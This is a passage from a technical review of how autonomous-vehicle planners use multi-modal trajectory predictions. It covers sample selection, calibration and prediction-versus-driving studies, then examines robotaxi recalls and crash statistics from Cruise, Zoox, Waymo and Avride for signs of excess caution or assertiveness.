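Ahn and colleagues needed almost 6,000 samples for each car at the intersection, and drawing that many takes time. In *Hilbert Space Embedding-based Trajectory Optimization for Multi-Modal Uncertain Obstacle Trajectory Prediction*, Sharma, Sharma and colleagues (2023) timed Trajectron++ on a scene with five vehicles. It took 0.08 seconds to produce 128 samples and 0.20 seconds to produce 1,024. They therefore drew 100 samples and planned with only ten of them, which makes the choice of those ten important.

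The comparison planner, developed by de Groot and colleagues in 2021, keeps the samples that most restrict the ego vehicle's current trajectory. This leaves out cars too distant to affect the plan, but it can also leave out the most likely manoeuvre of a nearby car. In one example, another vehicle has a 5% probability of moving into the ego vehicle's lane and a 95% probability of moving into the adjacent lane. The unlikely manoeuvre conflicts with the current trajectory, so the planner keeps only samples of that manoeuvre. It then steers the ego vehicle away from them, into the path the other vehicle will probably take.

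Sharma and colleagues choose ten of the 100 samples to represent the whole distribution. They give all 100 adjustable weights and minimise the difference between the original distribution and the weighted one. In the example, most of the chosen samples show the likely manoeuvre, and a few show the unlikely one. The planner uses the weights to estimate collision risk, and its plan avoids the likely manoeuvre.

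They compared the two methods in 100 constructed scenes of this kind, checking each plan against 1,000 fresh samples. On average, their plans collided in 2.8% of the samples, compared with 9.4% for the comparison planner. They also ran both methods on 1,300 nuScenes scenes with predictions from Trajectron++. Their method's plan collided with every fresh sample in only one scene, while the comparison planner's did so in roughly a quarter of the scenes.

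The two methods also calculated collision costs differently, so the choice of samples may not explain the whole gap. But when both used the new collision cost, randomly chosen sets of ten did almost as well on average as carefully chosen ones, with 93.13% of fresh samples free of collisions compared with 93.25%. Random samples tend to include each manoeuvre in proportion to its probability, so this result suggests that much of the harm came from selecting samples by how much they conflicted with the plan, regardless of how likely they were.

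A planner that kept all 100 samples as obstacles would not have made this mistake, because it would also have had to avoid the likely manoeuvre. But it faces a similar choice if no trajectory avoids both manoeuvres, so ignoring probabilities can reduce safety as well as progress. Suppose staying in the lane is safe only if the other vehicle takes the adjacent lane, while swerving is safe only if it does not. Each option violates the constraint for one manoeuvre, so a planner that ignores probabilities has no basis for choosing the option that is safe 95% of the time.

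### Matching traffic futures to the ego vehicle's plan

Probabilities can also depend on what the ego vehicle does. A joint predictor forecasts the ego vehicle and surrounding traffic together, so one mode might pair "the ego vehicle goes" with "the other car yields", and another "the ego vehicle waits" with "the other car crosses". In September 2026, Wang tested whether these pairings affect a planner's choices (*From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions*).

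The planner scores a candidate trajectory $c$ by averaging its cost over the predicted traffic futures. It gives more weight to futures whose predicted ego trajectory $x_m$ resembles the candidate:

$$\tilde{p}_m(c) \propto p_m\, e^{-d(c, x_m)/\ell}$$

Here $d$ is the average distance between the two trajectories, and $\ell$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. To remove the learned pairing, Wang combined each of the five learned ego trajectories with each of the five learned traffic futures. The combination of ego trajectory $i$ and traffic future $j$ received probability $p_i p_j / L$, where $L$ is the total probability of the five learned modes. This leaves the separate forecasts for the ego vehicle and the traffic unchanged, so ordinary prediction scores are identical.

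In tests on 1,400 recorded scenes from the Argoverse 2 dataset with twelve trained models, removing the pairing changed 3.0% of the planner's choices with $\ell = 4$ metres and 8.1% with $\ell = 1$ metre. At the sharper 1-metre setting, it changed the candidates' relative costs in 87.9% of cases, but the same candidate usually still had the lowest cost. The predicted modes were quite similar, so removing the pairing had less effect.

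In one scene, the planner with the learned pairing chose to accelerate towards 2 m/s² and cover 57.3 metres in six seconds, compared with 1 m/s² and 40.1 metres without the pairing. The pairing let the planner give less weight to traffic futures that did not fit the faster trajectory.

However, better pairing did not clearly improve outcomes. At the sharper setting, removing the pairing avoided 487 overlaps with recorded vehicles and caused 236 new ones. This advantage may have come from spreading the weight over more traffic futures, an average of 4.66 effective futures instead of 2.53. When Wang adjusted $\ell$ so that both versions spread their weight about equally, most of the difference in cost disappeared.

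The recorded vehicles could not respond to the chosen trajectory, and many recordings ended early. Only 15 of the 1,400 scenes had complete six-second data for every selected road user. The test therefore shows that pairing can change a plan, but not whether drivers would have yielded as predicted.

### Better prediction scores and better driving

Bouzidi and colleagues tested whether more accurate predictions improve driving. They selected 50 recorded nuPlan scenes in which the ego vehicle and another road user reached a conflict point at nearly the same time. They used two planners, one that used only the most likely mode and a branching planner that Bouzidi had developed with colleagues. The error below is minADE on standard test data, and the driving score runs from 0 to 1.

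| Predictor | Error | Most likely mode: speed | Collisions | Score | Branching: speed | Collisions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded future | 0 m | 9.2 m/s | 12% | 0.746 | 8.6 m/s | 2% | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 9.4 m/s | 14% | 0.654 | 8.2 m/s | 6% | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 8.9 m/s | 12% | 0.697 | 8.4 m/s | 8% | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 9.2 m/s | 16% | 0.697 | 8.2 m/s | 2% | 0.850 |
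| AutoBot | 0.60 m | 9.5 m/s | 14% | 0.585 | 8.2 m/s | 8% | 0.790 |

Wayformer had the smallest prediction error, but the branching planner scored higher with MTR-Mini, a version of MTR with 86% fewer parameters. Accuracy still mattered to some extent, since the branching planner's score fell to 0.748 when Bouzidi and colleagues replaced the learned models with simple rules based on a vehicle's current motion. The planner that used only the most likely mode scored 0.697 with these rules, the same as with MTR.

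Forecasts that shift between steps can hurt driving even if their average error is small. AutoBot's predictions shifted about twice as much as MTR's. When two modes have similar probabilities, a small shift can change which is more likely, and a planner that follows the most likely mode then changes its plan. Bouzidi and colleagues link this to jerky driving. The branching planner was less sensitive to these shifts because it planned for both modes.

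Using more modes does not fully explain the branching planner's lower collision rate. When both planners were given the recorded future, neither had any uncertainty about the other vehicles, yet one collided in 12% of scenes and the other in 2%. They must therefore differ in other ways, such as how they keep their distance. The test also had only 50 scenes, so each collision changes the rate by 2 percentage points.

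The speeds better show how much uncertainty slows the branching planner. It averaged 8.6 m/s when given the actual future and between 8.1 and 8.4 m/s with the learned predictors. Preparing for several possible futures made it only 2% to 6% slower in these scenes. Because the traffic was replayed, the planner could not save time by getting other drivers to yield.

### Whether a 5% mode happens 5% of the time

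Benchmark scores such as minADE do not show whether a planner can trust the mode probabilities. A predictor is well calibrated if, among all the modes to which it gives a probability of 5%, about 5% come true. Wang and colleagues note in their 2025 survey that calibration has received far less attention than other aspects of uncertainty in motion prediction. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into groups with similar probabilities:

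$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n} \left| f_b - \bar{p}_b \right|$$

Group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions, $\bar{p}_b$ is their average probability, and $f_b$ is the share that came true.

*CoSel* (2026) reports errors of 0.008 to 0.013 in mode probabilities in two simulated towns, depending on which sensors and shared information the predictor used. On average, the probabilities were close to the observed frequencies. But a low average error is weak evidence that the probabilities of rare modes are accurate. If a predictor gives a manoeuvre a probability of 1% and it happens 2% of the time, the error is only 0.01, even though the planner underestimates the danger by half.

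The study also checked predicted collision risks by sending imaginary vehicles through the recorded scenes at constant speed. Moderate predicted risks were too high. With detections from the car and roadside sensors, collisions occurred 24% of the time when the predicted risk was 35%, and 57% of the time when it was 75%. A planner using these estimates would be more cautious than its designers intended.

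Very low risk estimates, by contrast, were too low. Among trajectories with a predicted risk of zero, 7.1% hit another road user when the predictor used only the car's own detections. Adding roadside sensors reduced this to 2.9%, which suggests that many of these collisions involved road users the car had not detected. The recorded road users could not brake to avoid the imaginary vehicles, so these figures may overstate the danger.

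Wu and colleagues identify another reason to distrust low probabilities. When winner-take-all training produces near-copies of a manoeuvre, small changes in the data can move the credit from one copy to another. In a simple example with three true groups, the three predictions with the highest probabilities missed one of the groups. Letting nearby predictions share credit corrected this, and merging similar trajectories also improved the ranking. Neither remedy requires retraining the model, but a better ranking does not guarantee that a mode assigned a 1% probability occurs 1% of the time.

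These findings provide the best argument for avoiding every mode, because a plan that does so needs a correct list of what may happen but not correct probabilities. If a predictor gives a dangerous turn a probability of 0.1% when the true figure is 5%, the plan is still safe. Predictions also tend to be least accurate when road users interact, which is when accuracy matters most. Wayformer's error was 0.57 metres across nuPlan's test data but 0.87 metres in the interactive scenes that Bouzidi and colleagues selected.

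Even this argument holds only if the predicted futures include the right one. In *Mode Collapse Happens*, Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025) tested four predictors on nuScenes encounters in which two vehicles' paths met, checking whether any predicted future had the correct vehicle going first. Predictions generally improved as the vehicles got closer, but in some cases the models still missed the correct order just before it became inevitable.

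A contingency plan can allow for every predicted future without relying on the estimated probabilities, so unreliable probabilities are also a weak reason to insist on a single plan. When Cui, Casas and colleagues gave all futures equal probability, their contingency planner still travelled 4.4 metres farther than the single plan that used the estimated probabilities, and it had fewer collisions.

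## Evidence from robotaxis on public roads

Unlike recorded traffic, the people around a robotaxi can react to it. But operators publish little about how their planning software works, so a robotaxi stalling or braking hard is not by itself evidence that the planner was trying to avoid every predicted trajectory. A sensor fault, a wrong prediction, an overly wide safety margin or a lost data connection can cause the same behavior.

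Recall reports give the most detail. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles or their software must describe it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. These reports mostly cover faults that led to crashes or traffic violations, so they leave out cases where a car only waited too long.

### A left turn in San Francisco

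On 3 June 2022, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, began a left turn across oncoming traffic. An oncoming car was doing about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that this car would turn right, directly into the Cruise car's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a frontal collision. But the other car then left the turning lane, went straight and hit the right rear of the Cruise car.

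Cruise switched off such left turns and reduced its service area, then released new software on 6 July with better predictions. Cruise concluded that the new version would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash. The recall covered 80 cars. Cruise counted one crash of this kind in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic, but the true rate could easily be several times higher, because one crash is too few to estimate it precisely.

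The description fits a planner that acted on one predicted path better than one that tried to avoid them all, even though braking for a turn that never happened looks like excess caution. Cruise told NHTSA that the software had to decide between two risks and chose the one with the least potential for a serious collision. But a planner that tried to avoid both of the other car's predicted paths, turning right and going straight, might also have fallen back on braking hard if it found no path that was safe in both cases.

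### Too much caution and too little at Zoox

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, filed two recalls in 2025 for nearly opposite faults. The March recall covered 258 vehicles and addressed unnecessary hard braking. Zoox describes two crashes from April 2024, both involving test vehicles with a safety driver on board. In Las Vegas, the software braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside the car while a motorcyclist behind was accelerating, apparently to overtake. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox vehicle and crossed its lane from left to right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked. In both cases, the motorcycle hit the Zoox vehicle from behind.

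NHTSA found in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of which injured someone. Zoox conceded that its software may have "reacted over-cautiously". It updated its test vehicles in July 2024 and its driverless robotaxis in November, and told NHTSA that neither problem had recurred since April. Zoox had at first argued that neither was a defect, because the situations were rare and the crashes were not severe.

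These crashes are good evidence that a robotaxi can be too cautious, but not of what caused the caution. Claims Journal (2025) reports that one of the two problems arose when a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. Zoox's account is consistent with the planner treating an unlikely swerve as an obstacle, keeping too wide a margin around the cyclist's most likely path, or receiving a poor forecast.

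The May 2025 recall followed a crash in Las Vegas on 8 April. A car was creeping out of a driveway towards the lane of an empty Zoox robotaxi. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the fault to an "inaccurately confident prediction" that such a car will keep going when it actually stops. The Verge Today's *Amazon zoox recall robotaxi las vegas crash software fix* adds that the robotaxi slowed and steered right, predicting that the car would move on. The car stopped instead, and the robotaxi braked hard but still hit it. Nobody was hurt.

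The planner relied too heavily on one prediction of what the other car would do. If it had also been required to avoid the car in case it stopped, the robotaxi would not have swerved, or would at least have slowed down sooner. A contingency plan could have kept both responses open until the other driver's intention was clear.

Zoox found in simulation that the fault arose only above 40 mph. It paused all driverless driving for two days, then resumed it on slower roads until new software was ready on 17 April. A slower car has more time to correct a wrong prediction because it needs less distance to stop. Braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 27 metres to stop from 40 mph and 15 metres from 30 mph.

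### Thousands of hard stops at Cruise

Cruise's last recall over braking, in August 2024, covered its entire US fleet of 1,194 vehicles. NHTSA had opened an investigation in December 2022 after three crashes in which a Cruise car braked hard as another road user approached quickly from behind. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) lists three possible causes of the hard braking. The software might wrongly predict where a road user close behind would go, the sensors might measure less precisely at short range, or the car might react mistakenly to something ahead.

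According to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), investigators analysed 7,632 hard-braking events and found that Cruise cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured someone. The number of events is weak evidence of excess caution, because NHTSA counted every stop above certain thresholds, whether or not it was appropriate. Cruise argued that its cars made unexpected stops much less often than human drivers. It updated its perception, prediction and planning software, so it is unclear from the remedy which of the three mattered most.

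The same investigation covered cars that became immobilised in traffic. None of the cases NHTSA reviewed led to a crash or an injury, but the agency thought the danger depended heavily on where a car stopped and how visible it was.

### Waymo, Avride and the cost of going ahead

Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 because they sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (Waymo, 2025) traces this to the interaction of two features. Waymo had long programmed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, it changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes treated a waiting robotaxi as blocking the bus and moved it.

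Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It updated the cars in November 2025 to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. But The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents known to NHTSA happened after this update. NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 6 November 2026 into whether the remedy had worked.

The case shows that changing a car's predictions can change its behaviour even when the rule that uses them stays the same. It also shows that correcting excess caution with a separate instruction to keep moving is risky, because that instruction can apply when the car should wait.

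Waymo recalled robotaxis in June 2026 because they could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Just Auto's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction zones issue* attributes this to software that failed to recognise the zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. In the second case, avoiding one danger could send a car towards another, although Waymo did not say in its description whether the other hazards were predicted movements of vehicles.

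Regulators have also accused a newer company of driving too boldly. In May 2026, NHTSA began investigating Avride, which runs some of its cars on Uber's ride-hailing platform, after 16 crashes with one alleged minor injury. An operator was in the driver's seat each time. Cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for traffic ahead or hit objects partly blocking the road. The agency wrote in *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) that this behavior might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

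In August 2026, Avride recalled 223 vehicles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) describes sideways manoeuvres that the software could make inaccurately but with high confidence, without yielding properly to a car in the next lane. The remedy added constraints, including one that prevents a lane change when the software identifies a potential conflict. If even very unlikely predicted paths count as potential conflicts, the cars may now struggle to change lanes in dense traffic.

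### Stops with other causes

Many of the stops that attract public attention are unrelated to predicting other drivers. The Next Web (2026) reports that a system malfunction in April left more than 100 robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic in Wuhan. So many cars stopping together suggests a shared technical fault, because excess caution depends on the traffic around each car. A robotaxi may also stop because it has lost its connection to the operator, or because the traffic lights have lost power and it needs help deciding who goes first.

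Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes how, in June 2026, an empty robotaxi drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, then braked hard while trying to steer away. The car reversed with guidance from a remote worker. It had difficulty recognising the scene, not choosing among forecasts for other vehicles.

Unfamiliar situations are another cause. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as Waymo expands to 15 US cities and beyond, its cars keep meeting situations their software isn't prepared to handle. In other cases the cause is unknown. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who waited 50 minutes behind two Waymos at an intersection before calling the police. This resembles the freezing robot problem, but a software crash would look the same to a driver behind.

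### Who hits whom in rear-end crashes

A car that brakes without an obvious reason is easier to hit from behind, so rear-end crashes are a possible sign of excess caution. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared crashes of driverless vehicles with police-reported crashes of human drivers from 2021 to 2024. In the more serious rear-end crashes, robotaxis were the vehicle in front about 89% of the time, compared with 50% for human-driven vehicles. The ratio of crashes in which a robotaxi hit the vehicle ahead to crashes in which it was hit from behind was 0.121 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.23).

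That share could be high because others hit robotaxis more often or because robotaxis rarely hit anyone else. Telling these apart requires the number of crashes per mile. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) calculated this rate for Waymo's driverless cars from 2021 to 2024. They work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

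| | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Waymo hits a vehicle from behind | 91% lower |
| Another vehicle hits a Waymo from behind | 40% lower |

Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind less often per mile than they hit human-driven ones. But these crashes make up a larger share of Waymo's total, about $0.60 / 0.32 \approx 1.9$ times the human share, because the gap between Waymo and human drivers is even wider for crashes overall.

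The comparison has limits. According to Collision Repair Mag, only 64 of the police-reportable crashes involved Waymo, and its overall advantage ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. Waymo supplied its own mileage, and the mileage for human drivers could not be matched by time of day. A study of Waymo's driving up to January 2025 was less favourable in Phoenix, where ScienceBlog reports a slight increase in crashes where another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo.

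Robotaxis are often hit from behind for ordinary reasons. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious Waymo crashes from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 and found that in 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or red light in 24 of those crashes and for a passenger in four. It was moving in 13 and yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle in six. Needless caution could have contributed to some of the last 19, but yielding is often required, and a moving car may have had good reason to slow down.

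Sudden braking can also injure people without a crash, and crash statistics can easily miss these injuries. Richman (2026), in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, reports that abrupt braking and unpredictable manoeuvres in Waymo and Zoox vehicles have injured test drivers, some of whom needed months away from work.

### Measuring hesitation

Excess caution mainly wastes time, which crash records do not measure. It would be better to compare the gaps in traffic that robotaxis and human drivers accept when they turn or merge at the same place. If a robotaxi passes up six-second gaps that most drivers take, it is hesitating, even if it never crashes. Researchers would also need to know what its sensors could detect, since a parked van blocking the view may justify waiting.

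Jang's figures offer an indirect hint. They show how often a vehicle was standing still when the crash happened.

| Type of crash | Robotaxi stationary | Human-driven vehicle stationary |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles crossing on straight paths | 20.0% | 0.4% |
| One vehicle turning into another's path | 41.7% | 5.4% |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 64.7% | 6.3% |
| Rear-end | 52.1% | 64.6% |

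Robotaxis that stop halfway through junctions would produce this pattern in the first two rows, but so would robotaxis that brake in time to make unavoidable crashes milder. Operators must also report very minor contact that human drivers often don't report, such as a passing car scraping a stopped robotaxi.

Jang takes the rear-end figures as a sign that abrupt braking does not distort the comparison there. The figures are weak evidence of that, because a car hit while still braking does not count as stationary. They would look much the same if robotaxis braked abruptly and were hit from behind before stopping.

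One of Jang's results does fit cautious driving at junctions. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Waiting for large gaps could explain this, but so could better detection of oncoming cars or routes that avoid difficult left turns. A language model sorted the crashes by type from written descriptions. Its labels matched the reference data in 74% of the cases Jang could check, but none of those cases involved a turn across another vehicle's path.

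### Making robotaxis more assertive

Waymo has treated excessive caution as a problem. Chris Ludwick, one of its product managers, told The Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" (*Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, 2025). He said this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco's busy streets and that cars become disruptive when they are too passive.

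Some riders noticed an improvement. Human Progress' *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* quotes the newspaper's account of a San Francisco resident whose Waymo once waited several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She had avoided Waymos downtown, but now finds they manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver.

Others think the change went too far. A pedestrian told The Wall Street Journal that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front in a crosswalk. WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) describes abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns. Futurism quotes a witness who compared two Waymos weaving between lanes to an aggressive New York taxi driver.

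Complaints of both kinds continued in 2026. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found robotaxis had disrupted emergency responses and had close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. In November, California banned Waymo from its freeways after a series of incidents. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) reports that in one of them a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then suspended interstate driving nationwide.

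Ludwick's statement confirms that earlier cars were more passive than Waymo wanted, but it does not show that they avoided every predicted trajectory. Engineers can make a car more assertive without changing how many futures its planner considers, by narrowing its safety margins, accepting more risk, predicting that other road users will make room or increasing the planner's penalty for blocking traffic.

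### Separate predictions and end-to-end driving

The recall reports show that prediction is still an identifiable part of several deployed systems. Cruise listed prediction separately from planning in 2024, Zoox described a path planned from a wrong prediction in 2025, and Waymo blamed a change in its prediction method later that year. None of the companies disclosed in these reports how many trajectories the planner receives, whether they come with probabilities, or whether the planner treats them as hard constraints. The reports support the idea that wrong predictions cause bad driving, but they cannot show how often planners treat each predicted trajectory as an obstacle.

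In end-to-end driving, the network may never output other drivers' predicted trajectories, so a planner may have none to treat as obstacles. The network still has to act before it is clear what the other drivers will do.

Suppose engineers train such a network to copy human braking by minimising the squared error. Its best output $\hat{a}$ for an observation $x$ is then the average of what human drivers did:

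$$\hat{a}(x) = \mathbb{E}[a \mid x]$$

If 94% of drivers coast through a junction and 6% brake at 5 m/s² because they noticed something the sensors miss, the network learns the average and brakes at 0.3 m/s². That is pointless if the way is clear and far too weak if the car has to stop. Single-trajectory predictors have the same averaging problem, but here it affects the car's own actions. A network can avoid it by proposing several distinct plans, but the system then has to choose one.

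A network that copies how people coast towards a junction and replans many times a second may gain the main advantage of contingency planning without computing a tree of plans. However, it may copy the coasting without reliably learning when to brake, especially if dangerous turns are rare in its training data.

Engineers may therefore add a separate safety check that compares the network's plan with the predicted movements of other vehicles. If the check rejects any plan that conflicts with any prediction, it again treats every predicted trajectory as an obstacle and may block every plan to proceed that the network proposes. If the check considers only the most likely prediction, it can miss the kind of danger that the Zoox robotaxi missed in Las Vegas.
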